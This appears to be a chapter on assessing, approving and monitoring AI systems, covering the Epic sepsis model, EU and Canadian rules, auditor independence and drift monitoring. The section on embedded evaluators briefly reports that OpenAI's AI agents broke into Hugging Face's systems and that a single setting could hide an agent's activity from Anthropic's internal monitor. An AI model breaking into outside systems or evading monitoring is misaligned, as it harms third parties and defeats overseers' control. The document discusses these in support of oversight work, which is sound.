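When screening flags a system, reviewers examine its design, performance, possible harms and safeguards in depth. Regulators mostly leave the method to reviewers, who must therefore decide what counts as enough evidence. El Filali and Bedar point out that the EU's AI Act requires evaluation but doesn't specify what it should contain, and that US regulators are no more specific. The table lists the steps of a thorough assessment in order.

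| Step | Evidence that suffices | A weak file |
|---|---|---|
| Intended use and limits | The users, the decision they make, and when they must not rely on the system | "Supports clinical decisions" |
| Possible harms | A path from each kind of error to a particular group of people | A list of words such as "bias" and "inaccuracy" |
| Data and design | What each label records, who is missing, and why developers chose each input | The size of the data set |
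| Another place, a later time | Results from the site that will use the system, on records newer than the training data | A score on records set aside from the training data |
| Subgroups and rare conditions | Error rates for each group, with margins of error, and rare cases collected on purpose | One overall average |
| Use by people | Decisions that real users make with and without the system | The accuracy of the system alone |
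| Safeguards | The share of known errors that each safeguard catches | A description of the safeguard |
| Residual risk | The harm that remains, who bears it, and how uncertain the estimate is | "Low after mitigation" |

### An outside test of a sepsis alert

Sepsis is a severe reaction to infection that damages the organs. Early treatment saves lives, but doctors often cannot recognize sepsis while it is developing. Hundreds of US hospitals adopted a model, supplied by the health-records company Epic, that calculated each patient's risk every 15 minutes. The model did not need a review by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) first, according to Pew Charitable Trusts' *Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Health Care—but Not Without Human Oversight*.

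In June 2021, researchers at the University of Michigan published a test of the model on 38,455 stays at the university's hospital in 2018 and 2019. Patients had sepsis in 2,552 of those stays (7%). With the alert set at a score of 6, the model flagged 6,971 stays (18%) but missed 1,709 of the sepsis cases (67%). Only 12% of the flagged stays involved sepsis, so staff would have had to examine eight patients to find one case, even if they had responded only to the first alert for each patient.

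The researchers also measured the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis gets a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. Epic had reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83, but the researchers found 0.63, according to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*.

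The study covered one hospital and did not measure whether the model affected survival. Doctors recognised sepsis in many of the patients the model missed. The model also added little to what they already knew. It flagged only 183 patients (7% of those with sepsis) whom staff had not given antibiotics in time.

### Intended use and possible harms

Epic and the Michigan researchers got different results partly because they measured different things. Epic counted sepsis as starting when a clinician acted on it, for instance by ordering antibiotics. The researchers wanted to know whether the model could warn staff before that, so they left out scores from after a clinician had intervened. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, said Epic's analysis was not wrong but used a definition that meant little to hospitals or patients. A hospital that had first written down that it wanted the model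 to warn staff about sepsis they had not yet noticed could have seen that Epic's figures did not measure this.

Reviewers should also count the people who fall outside a system's stated limits. Epic advises hospitals using the second version of its sepsis model, released in 2022, to disregard scores from a patient's first hour unless a complete blood count is available. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) had to exclude between 10% and 30% of sepsis cases at each of four health systems because of this limit.

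The next step is to trace each kind of error to the people it could harm. If nurses rely on the alert, they may check unflagged patients less often, so a missed case could mean later treatment. A false alarm can lead to unnecessary antibiotics for one patient and take a nurse away from another, who may not have had an alert.

The EU's Agency for Fundamental Rights (FRA, 2025) found that many of those who develop, sell or use AI in high-risk areas do not know how to assess risks to fundamental rights systematically. The agency conducted 38 interviews in five countries, according to Agence Europe's *European Union Agency for Fundamental Rights calls for better assessment of impact*. These interviews are enough to show that the problem exists, but not how common it is.

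### Data and design

Epic built its first model on more than 400,000 patient encounters at three health systems from 2013 to 2015, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model*. That was plenty of data, but the labels were poor because Epic identified sepsis from billing records, and hospitals and departments bill for it differently. The model also used antibiotics as an input, so a patient's score could rise because a doctor already suspected an infection.

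Other systems can have similar faults. A bank only sees whether the people it lends to repay, so its records cannot show directly whether the applicants it refused would have repaid. A CV-ranking tool trained on past hiring decisions learns which applicants recruiters preferred, and they may not be the ones who did the job well. Before running any tests, reviewers can find such problems by asking what each label records and when each input becomes available.

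### Testing in another place and at a later time

Developers usually set aside part of their data for testing. This shows whether a model works on new patients from the same hospitals, but those patients have the same doctors, billing habits and laboratory routines as the training patients. In outside tests, the AUC of Epic's first sepsis model ranged from 0.47, slightly worse than chance, to 0.83, according to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*. A hospital could not have known how well the model would perform there without testing it on its own patients.

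The second version did better. Wong and colleagues tested it on 227,091 hospital visits between 2023 and 2025, after each health system had adjusted it to its own past patients.

| Health system | AUC | Score at which the model catches 60% of cases | Flagged patients who had sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 0.82 | 14 | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 0.85 | 29 | 26% |
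| Emory Healthcare | 0.90 | 37 | 25% |
| MetroHealth | 0.92 | 35 | 20% |

The first version's AUC at the same sites ranged from 0.65 to 0.84. Epic's own figures for the later version, 0.83 to 0.86, proved largely accurate. But each site needed a different cut-off, even though the software was the same. With Emory's cut-off of 37, Michigan would have caught fewer than 60% of its cases.

The cleanest test at a new site is a silent one, in which the system scores real patients but staff do not see the results. The researchers could not test both versions silently at once because the hospitals depended on the alerts. The alerts could therefore have helped to create some of the cases the model predicted, because the researchers counted a patient as having sepsis only if staff had ordered antibiotics and taken a culture, and an alert could prompt staff to do both. Sepsis rates did not change noticeably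 after the hospitals introduced the model, so the effect was probably small.

### Subgroups and rare conditions

A model can perform poorly for a small group even when its average performance is good. Wong and colleagues compared the second model's performance by age, sex, race and ethnicity. They found no major differences except those that tracked how common sepsis was in each group.

Small groups make such comparisons imprecise. MetroHealth had 103,818 visits, but only 30 of its sepsis cases were in Asian patients. If a model caught 18 of those 30 (60%), the 95% margin of error would be about 18 percentage points, so the model's true sensitivity for the group could be anywhere from 42% to 78%. Reducing the margin to 5 points would take about 370 cases. A finding of "no significant difference" for a group of 30 therefore rules out only very large differences. Reviewers can combine data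 from several sites or collect more cases from the group.

Rare conditions also need to be tested separately. Sepsis that begins in hospital is harder to predict than sepsis already present on arrival, and the second model did best at the sites where most cases began in the emergency department. The researchers did not test the two kinds separately, so a hospital that wants the alert for its intensive care unit still has to run that test itself.

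For a system that writes text, reviewers may not know in advance which failures to look for. El Filali and Bedar recommend having people read the system's outputs and sort the failures into types. They warn against relying on ready-made scores such as ROUGE, which counts how many words or phrases a text shares with a reference text. A summary of a loan application that left out the word "not" would get an excellent ROUGE score even though the omission reversed the meaning of a sentence.

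### Testing with the people who use the system

Accurate predictions are useless if staff ignore them. STAT's *In the battle of sepsis algorithms, performance alone doesn’t predict victory* reports that the first version of the sepsis model sent so many alerts that doctors ignored them or hospitals turned them off. At the cut-offs in the table, the second version still produced 21 to 35 alerts for each one followed by sepsis within 12 hours. A hospital can silence repeat alerts for eight hours, which greatly reduces the number of alerts but does not make any single alert more likely to be right.

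The strongest evidence comes from trials that compare people's outcomes with and without the system. Such trials are rare in medicine, as the title of *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* shows.

For a cheaper test, a bank could give 20 loan officers the same 50 past applications, show each officer the system's recommendation for a random half of them, and include some recommendations that the bank knows to be wrong. If the officers make more mistakes when they see a wrong recommendation than when they see none, they are trusting the system too much, which a file containing only the system's accuracy rate would not show.

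### Safeguards and residual risk

Reviewers can test a safeguard by giving it known errors. Suppose the lending system wrongly refuses 200 applicants a year, and an officer reviews every refusal. The bank mixes 100 known wrongful refusals into the officer's ordinary work, and the officer overturns 70 of them. At that rate, the officer would miss 60 of the 200 real errors. If a third of those 60 applicants appeal and win, about 40 people a year will still be wrongly refused.

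That figure is the residual risk, and it is uncertain. A result of 70 out of 100 has a margin of error of about 9 points, so the true number probably lies between 28 and 52. It could be higher if the officer guessed which cases were planted, or if the planted errors were easier to spot than real ones. A good file gives the range and these doubts, and lists whatever the reviewers could not test, so that whoever decides whether to approve the system knows what risk they would be accepting.

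### Safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Engineers have long written safety cases for nuclear plants and railways, and developers of self-driving vehicles now write them too. They start with the overall claim that the system is safe enough and split it into smaller claims until each is specific enough to test. For each small claim, they give evidence and an argument that the evidence supports it.

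Suppose a hospital wants to claim that the second sepsis model is safe enough to use with its adult patients, alongside the staff's usual checks. Part of a safety case based on the Michigan results might look like this.

| Claim | Evidence | Argument | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model can tell which patients here are likely to develop sepsis | AUC of 0.82 over 32,642 visits | The test used this hospital's own patients | It left out 30% of sepsis cases, because of the first-hour limit |
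| Staff can cope with the alerts | 13% of flagged patients had sepsis | Nurses have time to examine about eight patients per case | Nobody has measured the nurses' time |
| Patients whom the model misses get care as good as before | None yet | Staff will keep making their usual checks | Treatment times for these patients, before and after |

Laying out the claims this way makes it easy to see that the third is the weakest. No accuracy figure can support it, and it matters most to the 40% of sepsis patients whom the model would miss at this cut-off. The hospital could collect the missing evidence or make a more modest overall claim, for example that the model is safe enough for a three-month trial in which staff record treatment times.

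A team writing a safety case knows the conclusion it wants, so it can easily collect supporting evidence and overlook the rest. One remedy is to have someone outside the team write the strongest objections to each claim and require the team to answer them with evidence. Making the safety case longer does not solve the problem, because weak arguments are harder to find in a long document.

### Who does the assessment under EU law

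The EU's AI Act splits the work between providers and deployers. Before a provider puts a high-risk system on the market, it must complete a *conformity assessment* showing that the system meets the Act's requirements. Some providers may do this themselves. Others need a *notified body*, an outside organisation that a national authority has designated to carry out these assessments. The table follows the European Commission's *Article 43* and the European Union's amendments of July 2026.

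| High-risk system | Who carries out the conformity assessment |
|---|---|
| Listed uses other than biometrics, such as recruitment and credit | The provider |
| Biometrics, if the provider has fully applied harmonised standards or the Commission's common specifications | The provider or a notified body, as the provider prefers |
| Other biometrics | A notified body |
| Regulated products, such as medical devices | Whoever the product's own law requires, with the AI requirements added |

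For most listed uses, providers therefore assess their own systems. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Annex VI*, the provider verifies that its quality management system meets the Act's requirements, examines its technical documents to see whether the AI system does too, and confirms that its development process and monitoring plans match those documents. No outsider has to approve the result before the system goes on sale.

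A notified body has much stronger powers under the European Commission's *Annex VII*. It can examine the training and test data and demand further tests. If the provider's tests do not satisfy it, it must run its own. It can also get access to the trained model, but only after other reasonable means have failed. If the system does not comply, the notified body must refuse a certificate and give detailed reasons. If the fault lies in the training data, the provider must retrain the system before applying again.

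The Commission can extend outside assessment to the other listed uses, but it would have to consider how well self-assessment works and whether there are enough notified bodies. A CV-ranking tool can affect as many people as a biometric system, so the main argument for letting its provider self-assess is that outside reviewers are scarce.

Some deployers must also carry out a *fundamental-rights impact assessment* before they first use a high-risk system. According to the European Commission's *Article 27*, this duty applies to public bodies and private companies that provide public services, for all the listed uses except critical infrastructure. It also applies to any deployer that uses AI to judge people's creditworthiness or to price life and health insurance. The assessment has six parts:

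- how the deployer will use the system
- for how long and how often
- which groups of people it is likely to affect
- the specific risks of harm to those groups
- how people will oversee the system
- what the deployer will do if the harm occurs, including how people can complain

The deployer then sends the results to the national market surveillance authority. A bank that builds its own lending system is both provider and deployer, so it has to do both assessments. A city government that uses a bought CV-ranking tool does only the deployer's assessment. A private company that uses the same tool for ordinary recruitment does neither, although its applicants face similar risks.

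None of the six parts requires the deployer to measure anything, so the bank could describe the risk of wrongful refusals without finding out how many there are. Since July 2026, a deployer can also reuse relevant parts of its data-protection assessment. This avoids duplicated work, but a privacy assessment may contain little about, for example, how a wrongly refused applicant can appeal. *Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments in the EU’s AI Act* argues that these duties are only a minimum for public bodies and that national authorities may scrutinise systems more rigorously.

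### Recalls of medical devices

If clinical testing finds serious faults, devices that reach the market without it should be recalled more often. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) looks for this pattern in 950 AI devices cleared by the FDA. Nearly all such devices reach the market through the 510(k) route, which requires a new device to be substantially equivalent to an existing one but does not require prospective tests on people.

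The researchers matched the devices to the FDA's recall records in November 2024. Sixty devices (6.3%) accounted for 182 recalls, 43% of which came within a year of clearance. Most of the recalls were for diagnostic or measurement errors. The odds of a recall were 2.8 times as high for devices with no reported clinical validation (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 4.7), after adjustment for manufacturer type, medical specialty and period of clearance.

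The study shows an association that could have several explanations. The researchers relied on public summaries, so some companies may have tested a device without reporting it. Companies listed on the stock market made 53% of the devices but accounted for 92% of the recalls. The researchers suggest that investors may push these companies to launch quickly, but the companies may also sell more units, which gives users more chances to notice a fault. A device with no recall may still be unsafe, because someone has to discover a problem before the device can be recalled.

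*Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) covers 903 devices, most of which were probably also in the earlier study. Manufacturers had recalled 7.8% of those without a clinical study and 2.6% of those with one. Adjusting for other features removed much of this gap. For a typical device with no reported safety problems, the estimated chance of a recall within a year was 4.9% without a clinical study and 3.7% with one, and the uncertainty ranges overlapped almost completely. Recall rates differed far more by whether a device included hardware. Manufacturers had recalled 12.1% of products that combined software with hardware and 2.1% of software sold alone.

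However, the analysis also controlled for reported faults, such as wrong outputs. If poor testing causes recalls by letting such faults through, controlling for them hides part of its effect. The true link between poor testing and recalls is probably weaker than the raw figures suggest but stronger than the adjusted ones suggest.

Their results are also a reason to test systems with the people who use them. Problems with how people used a device were the most common kind reported, affecting 12 of the 43 recalled devices.

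Even a reported clinical study may contain little that reviewers can use. *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use* reports that 13 of the same 43 recalled devices had such a study. Only four of those studies gave details of their design, two gave results by age and one gave results by sex.

### Whether assessments change anything

A common complaint is that staff complete assessments because they have to and then file them away. The EU's procedures allow this, since a provider can assess itself and a deployer can describe risks it has never measured. El Filali and Bedar argue that results should directly determine whether an organisation deploys a system, expands its use or withdraws it.

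Some assessments change how a model is released. OpenAI's cybersecurity tests of Astra, for example, led the company to restrict the model and delay parts of its release.

The sepsis model is a less clear case. Epic replaced it with a better one and adopted a clinical definition of sepsis, as the Michigan researchers would have wanted. But Epic says it began work on the new model in February 2021, four months before the study came out (*Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm*, Becker's Hospital Review, 2022). The study may have influenced the new model, but it cannot have been the reason Epic started work on it.

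Publishing the finding that the model missed two-thirds of cases was evidently not enough to make hospitals stop using it. More than 100 healthcare organisations were still using the original version in August 2025, four years after the study. Four sites, including the University of Michigan's own hospital, used it for alerts until they installed the new version, which Michigan did in late 2024. Michigan's managers may have had good reasons for continuing to use it, such as local adjustments or the lack of a ready replacement.

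An organisation can make its assessments harder to ignore by deciding, before seeing any data, which results would lead it to refuse or change a system. A hospital might commit in writing not to switch on a sepsis alert that misses more than half of cases or makes staff examine more than ten patients to find one case. At Michigan, the original model would have failed the first condition and passed the second.

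The organisation can also track the outcomes of its in-depth assessments. If 40 in a row end in approval without a single change, the systems may all have been sound, but reviewers may also be missing faults, since screening is supposed to send them the riskier systems. The organisation could test this by giving its reviewers a system with a serious fault that it already knows about.

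## Deciding on deployment and keeping the reviewers independent

After reviewers finish an in-depth assessment, someone has to decide whether people may use the system, and the options are not limited to yes and no.

| Decision | When it makes sense | What the record must contain |
|---|---|---|
| Approve | The evidence covers the intended use, and the remaining risk is acceptable | The use, the version of the system, and the date the approval lapses |
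| Approve with limits | The system is safe enough for some users or decisions | Each limit, and who checks that staff keep to it |
| Pilot | Only real use can supply the missing evidence | What staff will measure, for how long, and which results would end the pilot |
| Send back | The fault looks repairable | The fault, and the test the repaired system must pass |
| Refuse | No affordable safeguard makes the risk acceptable | The reasons, in case someone submits the same system under another name |
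| Waive a requirement | The system fails a requirement, but the organisation has a strong reason to use it anyway | The requirement, the reason, who agreed, and when the waiver ends |

Every record should also name the person who accepts the residual risk, and that person needs the power to switch the system off. For the bank's lending system, the record might name the head of lending as accepting an estimated 28 to 52 wrongful refusals a year. If the reviewers accepted the risk themselves, they would later be checking their own decision.

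An approval should lapse on a fixed date, or earlier if the system or its use changes, and the owner should then have to ask for a renewal. Without an expiry date, the system stays in use until somebody gathers enough evidence against it, and a pilot with no end date becomes an approval that nobody had to justify.

### How authority rises with the tier in Canada

Canada bases these decisions on the impact level that a federal department gets from its scored questionnaire. The table follows the 2023 version of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, except for the peer-review row, which comes from the Government of Canada's newer *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems*.

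| | Level I | Level II | Level III | Level IV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peer review | None | At least one expert | At least one expert | At least two experts and two independent reports |
| Notice to the people affected | None | A plain-language notice | A notice and published documentation | As at Level III |
| Human involvement | The system may decide alone | The system may decide alone | A human makes the final decision | A human makes the final decision |
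| Approval to operate | None | None | Deputy head, the department's top official | Treasury Board, a committee of ministers |

The requirements change most between Levels II and III. A project that drops from III to II because of the 15% deduction for safeguards no longer needs the deputy head's approval or a human to make the final decision.

The Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024) proposed to fill gaps in the requirements for the lowest levels. An assistant deputy minister would approve systems at Levels I and II, staff would be able to override those systems' decisions, and departments would give notice at every level. The government amended the directive in June 2025 and reported in *Progress on AI in government* that the changes strengthened senior-level accountability.

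Peer reviewers first check the questionnaire and should stop the review if the answers don't match the evidence. Otherwise, they report on such things as data quality, fairness and security. The department writes a response, and the assistant deputy minister responsible for the program considers both documents before launch. The reviewers do not make the decision, and the department may reject a recommendation if it gives reasons. The guide encourages the department to publish those reasons but does not require it.

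The department also chooses the reviewers and may pay them. The guide treats payment as a possible conflict of interest and suggests sending the fee to the reviewer's institution. It recommends reviewers from outside the department and warns against two departments reviewing each other's systems. These precautions are sensible, but a department can still pick an expert it expects to be lenient. Reviewers also don't have to reproduce the system's results, so a review may consist mostly of reading documents the department supplied.

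### Waivers in the US government

The US memorandum M-25-21 sets minimum practices for high-impact AI, including testing before deployment, human oversight and a way to appeal. Agencies must stop or pause systems that do not meet them, according to the law firm Hunton's summary, *OMB Issues Revised Policies on AI Use and Procurement by Federal Agencies*. A waiver lets an agency use a system without one or more of these practices. The National Archives, for example, lets its chief AI officer grant waivers only in "exceptional circumstances" and with a written determination, the National Law Review reports.

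Agencies must publish their waivers with a justification. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2026) also calls for information about waivers alongside agencies' yearly inventories. But it is unclear how many waivers agencies have granted or on what grounds. The combined inventory also leaves out the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies, according to FedScoop.

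An agency can avoid the minimum practices without a waiver by deciding that a use is not high-impact, as agencies did for 110 uses that the memorandum presumed were, so a low number of waivers would not show that agencies follow the rules. Waivers at least show that an agency knows which requirement its system fails. To judge them, outsiders would need to see the number of waivers alongside the number of high-impact uses, and which practice each waiver removed.

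### Builders, challengers and auditors

Banks and many other large companies divide responsibility for a system among three groups. The first builds and runs it, and is accountable for the results. The second challenges the first group's work, and can demand changes or advise against approval. The third, internal audit, checks whether the other two did their jobs. For the lending system, auditors might pick ten approvals and check whether the reviewers saw the evidence they asked for, whether staff kept to the limits, and whether anyone noticed when an approval lapsed. They would not repeat the whole assessment. Auditors usually report to the board, because their findings may embarrass the managers who run the first two groups.

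An organisation can have all three groups and still get little real challenge. If the lending department pays for each review, it can decline to fund the test most likely to find a fault. If the reviewers work for the head of lending, whose bonus depends on the number of loans, they will hesitate to oppose a launch.

Release dates can do as much damage. Suppose a bank announces that its lending system will start on 1 June, and reviewers get the file in mid-May. A silent test would take two months, so they can either object to the whole launch or approve the system with a promise to test it later. Many will approve it, and some banks formally allow a model to run under limits before its validation is finished. Canada's guide suggests planning one to three months for a peer review. An organisation could go further and count that time only from when reviewers have a complete file, so that a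 late file delays the launch instead of shortening the review.

Reviewers from outside a project know less about it and may find faults only when they are expensive to fix. They can advise the builders early on, as long as someone else later judges the parts those reviewers helped to design. The organisation should also record each objection that a manager overrules, with the manager's name, and send the list to the board.

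### An experiment with pollution auditors

Evidence that such arrangements affect what reviewers report comes from the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, many heavily polluting plants there have had to submit a yearly audit by a firm they choose and pay. As safeguards, a firm could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row, and the regulator could decertify auditors who filed false reports.

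Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different system on 473 plants in 2009 and 2010. They randomly chose about half the plants for the new system, which had four parts:

- The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random.
- A central fund paid a flat 45,000 rupees per audit. Other plants reported paying about 24,000, which was less than a full set of measurements typically cost.
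- Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, the more accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

The researchers also had the colleges check some of the other plants to see how honestly auditors reported under the old system. Auditors at these plants reported 7% of airborne particle readings above the legal limit, while the colleges found 59% above it. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the limit.

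The new system cut these false reports by about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported higher pollution under the new one, so the improvement did not come only from recruiting more honest firms. Some false reporting continued under the new system, where 39% of auditors' particle readings fell just below the limit, compared with 14% of the colleges' readings.

Plants under the new system then polluted less, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how widely readings vary). A few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group account for part of this, and capping the most extreme readings reduces the difference to between 0.11 and 0.14. The share of readings within the limit barely changed, because mainly the worst polluters cleaned up. These plants faced the greatest risk of severe penalties if their pollution was reported honestly.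 The regulator threatened closure or cut off utilities in over 70% of cases where pollution was more than ten times the limit, but in under 10% of cases where it was less than 1.5 times the limit.

The researchers introduced the four parts together, so the experiment can't show how much each contributed. However, reported pollution jumped when accuracy pay began, which suggests that the bonus had its own effect. The researchers also argue that the parts depend on each other. For example, higher pay without checks would leave plants free to bribe their auditors.

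### How far the result applies to AI

Duflo and colleagues caution that their findings may not hold in other sectors, but the same conflict of interest is common in AI. Canadian departments choose their own peer reviewers, New York employers commission their own bias audits, and Illinois's SB 315 requires large frontier developers to hire a third party each year to audit their compliance. AI regulators might adopt safeguards like Gujarat's limit on repeat audits and its threat of decertification, but in Gujarat these did not keep auditors honest by themselves.

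The remedy is harder to transfer to AI evaluation. A second team can measure the same chimney a week later and expect a similar number. A second team can also rerun an AI system on the same test cases, so repeat checks would work for error rates. They would work less well for judgements, such as whether a safeguard is adequate, because two honest reviewers may disagree. Paying reviewers for accuracy on such judgements could push them to guess what the checker will say.

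Gujarat also had dozens of audit firms to assign and a regulator that could shut plants down. AI has fewer qualified reviewers, and honest reports may change little if nobody acts on them. The pollution results suggest this, since plants slightly over the limit were unlikely to be punished and did not clean up.

A large organisation could copy most of the experiment internally without waiting for a regulator. It could fund reviews from a central budget, choose each system's reviewers at random from those with the right skills, and have a second team repeat a fifth of the tests without warning.

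### Placing outside assessors inside frontier laboratories

Outsiders usually test frontier models through an external interface, which shows them little about how a developer uses its models internally. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, September 2026) proposes placing independent evaluators inside AI companies, with access to systems, staff and documents similar to that of employees who do the same kind of work.

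Two trials had already taken place. In March 2026 a staff member from the evaluation organisation METR spent three weeks attacking part of the system that Anthropic uses to monitor its internal AI agents. METR found several previously unknown weaknesses. For instance, changing a single setting could mislabel an agent's activity and make it much less likely to be monitored. METR said this flaw would have been very hard to spot without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure.

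That summer, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI investigating how its AI agents had broken into Hugging Face's systems. The investigators could not query the model involved or directly access the relevant infrastructure data, and they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable. The chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI have since promised to host embedded evaluators.

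Charnock and colleagues want these assessments to run continuously and to cover at least how developers monitor their internal agents, what those agents have permission to do, and whether the models are aligned. Evaluators would publish a detailed report at least once a quarter. Developers could remove sensitive information but not unfavourable findings, and evaluators would say whether a removal affected their conclusions.

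Concerns would go first to a senior employee formally responsible for the company's response. Serious or unresolved ones would go to the board or another oversight body, such as OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee or Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust. As the practice matures, evaluators would take particularly serious concerns to a government body if the other routes failed. That step will achieve little unless the body has legal power to act, which a voluntary arrangement cannot give it.

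Developers may object that evaluators will learn trade secrets, including some they were never meant to see. The researchers reply that companies can supply the computers, limit and log access, and screen whatever leaves the building. Evaluators could also agree not to join a competitor for a set period, which might make them less of a risk than employees who can move directly to a rival.

Evaluators may also find things that expose a company to lawsuits. A US court once ordered the bank Capital One to hand over a consultant's report on a data breach. Companies that volunteer for scrutiny could therefore be worse off than those that refuse it. Charnock and colleagues accept that developers will have to bear much of this risk, but they suggest ways to limit it, such as a clause that would let a developer withdraw before evaluators publish their findings. Such a clause would be a mistake, because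 a developer could use it to suppress the reports that outsiders most need, much as Gujarat's plants could avoid auditors who reported honestly.

Assessments take up the time of engineers, lawyers and security staff, and leave the few qualified evaluators less time for other work. The researchers suggest standard contracts and a dedicated company contact, and expect the benefits to outweigh the burden. OpenAI's experience supports them to some extent. The company said that the Hugging Face incident had "incurred great cost and delays to frontier research", though nobody knows whether embedded evaluators would have prevented it.

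Capture is a harder problem. Evaluators who spend months in a company's offices may come to share its staff's assumptions, hope for a job there, or soften a report to keep their access. Duflo and colleagues cite research suggesting that auditors find it psychologically impossible to stay impartial when deeply involved in a client's interests. Their results are more encouraging, since the same audit firms reported more honestly when their incentives changed. But those auditors visited each plant for about three days a year, so the experiment provides little evidence about people who work alongside a company's staff every day.

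Charnock and colleagues propose that evaluators and developers agree on terms for independence in advance, and that evaluators keep editorial control. To guard against capture, evaluators would need a ban on joining the company they assessed, like the one-year restriction on some senior US bank examiners. A ban on joining competitors only protects the developer's secrets. Developers could also pay into a common fund and let an outside body choose the evaluators, so that no company could replace a team that criticized it with a friendlier one.

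## Monitoring performance after deployment

Even an honest, independent assessment only shows how a system performed when reviewers tested it. The system may later become less accurate because of *drift*, a change over time in its inputs or in how those inputs relate to outcomes. Monitoring lets an organisation detect this loss of accuracy before it does more harm.

### How models age

Vela, Sharp and colleagues (2022), in *Temporal quality degradation in AI models*, measured how the performance of AI models changes with age. They collected 32 sets of dated records covering flight delays at 15 US airports, the prices of 11 shares, waiting times at four outpatient facilities, and the temperature and humidity in Basel. On each set they trained four common types of model, from a linear formula to a neural network. They simulated thousands of deployments, each time training a model on one year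 of data and testing it on data from a randomly chosen later date.

Performance got worse as the models aged in 91% of the 128 combinations of model and dataset. Some models declined gradually, while others worked well for a long time and then failed abruptly. In a third group, the typical error stayed fairly low but individual errors became much less predictable. An organisation that tracks only a model's average error would not notice this change.

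The researchers had excluded datasets with sudden changes, so these failures came without an obvious warning in the data. On one dataset, the neural network began to fail after a year, while the linear model stayed accurate throughout. Watching the data alone is therefore not enough to tell when a particular model needs attention.

The 91% figure does not measure how much worse the models became. All of them predicted quantities, such as minutes of delay, and none was a language model. Some of the tasks were also bound to defeat some models. For example, a random forest, one of the four types, cannot predict a share price higher than any in its training data, so it will fail on a share that keeps rising. The study is good evidence that ageing is common, but a bank cannot use it to work out how long its own lending model will stay accurate.

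### Writing a monitoring plan

A monitoring plan states what the organisation will measure, what it will compare the results with, how often it will check, which results count as a warning or a reason to stop, and who must respond and by when. Organisations have few standards to copy. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) reports that participants at three workshops held in 2025 by NIST, the US standards agency, said it was often unclear what to monitor and asked how to set baselines and limits.

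The table gives an illustrative plan for the bank's lending system, assuming about 1,000 applications and 1,000 new loans a month across its branches and partners.

| What may change | Measure | Baseline | How often | Warning | Stop | Who acts, and by when |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Applicants' credit scores, in five bands | Shares in the year before launch | Monthly | Any band moves by 5 percentage points | None | Model team checks accuracy within ten working days |
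| Link between inputs and outcomes | New borrowers who miss a payment within three months | The 2% that the model predicts | Monthly | 3% | 4% | Model's owner, within five working days |
| Staff behaviour | Planted wrongful refusals that officers overturn | 70 of 100, from the in-depth assessment | Quarterly | Fewer than 60 | Fewer than 50 | Head of lending, within a week |
| Harm | Appeals that refused applicants win | About 20 a year | Daily, for the month so far | 5 in a month | 10 in a month | Duty manager, within a day |

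The changes in the first two rows need separate measures because they need different repairs. If more young people apply, the inputs have changed, but the model's predictions for each applicant may still be correct. If interest rates rise and the same kinds of borrower start to miss payments, the link between inputs and outcomes has changed and the model's predictions for those borrowers are wrong. Feng, Phillips and colleagues (2022) point out in *Clinical artificial intelligence quality improvement* that a fall in accuracy can come from either cause, so the team cannot tell from accuracy figures alone what to fix.

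Staff behaviour can also change while the model and the applicants stay the same. Officers who have seen hundreds of sensible refusals may stop reading them, and the bank would then lose a safeguard that worked in the assessment. The NIST workshops identified such changes as a gap, and one participant asked how to document how people's behaviour shifts as they use a system. Automatic surveys are a weak substitute for measuring these shifts, since participants expected most users to ignore them and only unhappy ones to reply.

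Harm needs its own row because it can grow even if the other three measures stay the same. If a bank receives twice as many applications and its error rate doesn't change, it wrongly refuses twice as many people.

The baseline should come from the organisation's own users, because a supplier's figures may not apply to them, as hospitals found with the sepsis model. If the work is seasonal, the baseline should cover a full year. The limits also have to allow for chance. At a baseline of 20 successful appeals a year, a month with five or more would occur by chance about once in three years, so five in a month is a useful warning limit.

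How often to check depends on how quickly harm accumulates. If a fault would make the bank wrongly refuse ten extra people a week, and the bank will tolerate no more than 40 such refusals, it has four weeks to detect and stop the fault. A monthly check followed by a two-week investigation would be too slow.

### The population stability index

Banks commonly track changes in inputs with the *population stability index*. They sort applicants into score bands, then compare each band's current share, *a*, with its expected share, *e*, which usually comes from the data used to build the model. The index is the sum of (*a* − *e*) ln(*a*/*e*) over all bands. It is zero if no band's share has changed, and each change adds to it.

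| Score band | Expected share | Current share | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (lowest) | 20% | 10% | 0.069 |
| 2 | 20% | 15% | 0.014 |
| 3 | 20% | 20% | 0 |
| 4 | 20% | 25% | 0.011 |
| 5 (highest) | 20% | 30% | 0.041 |
| **Total** | | | **0.135** |

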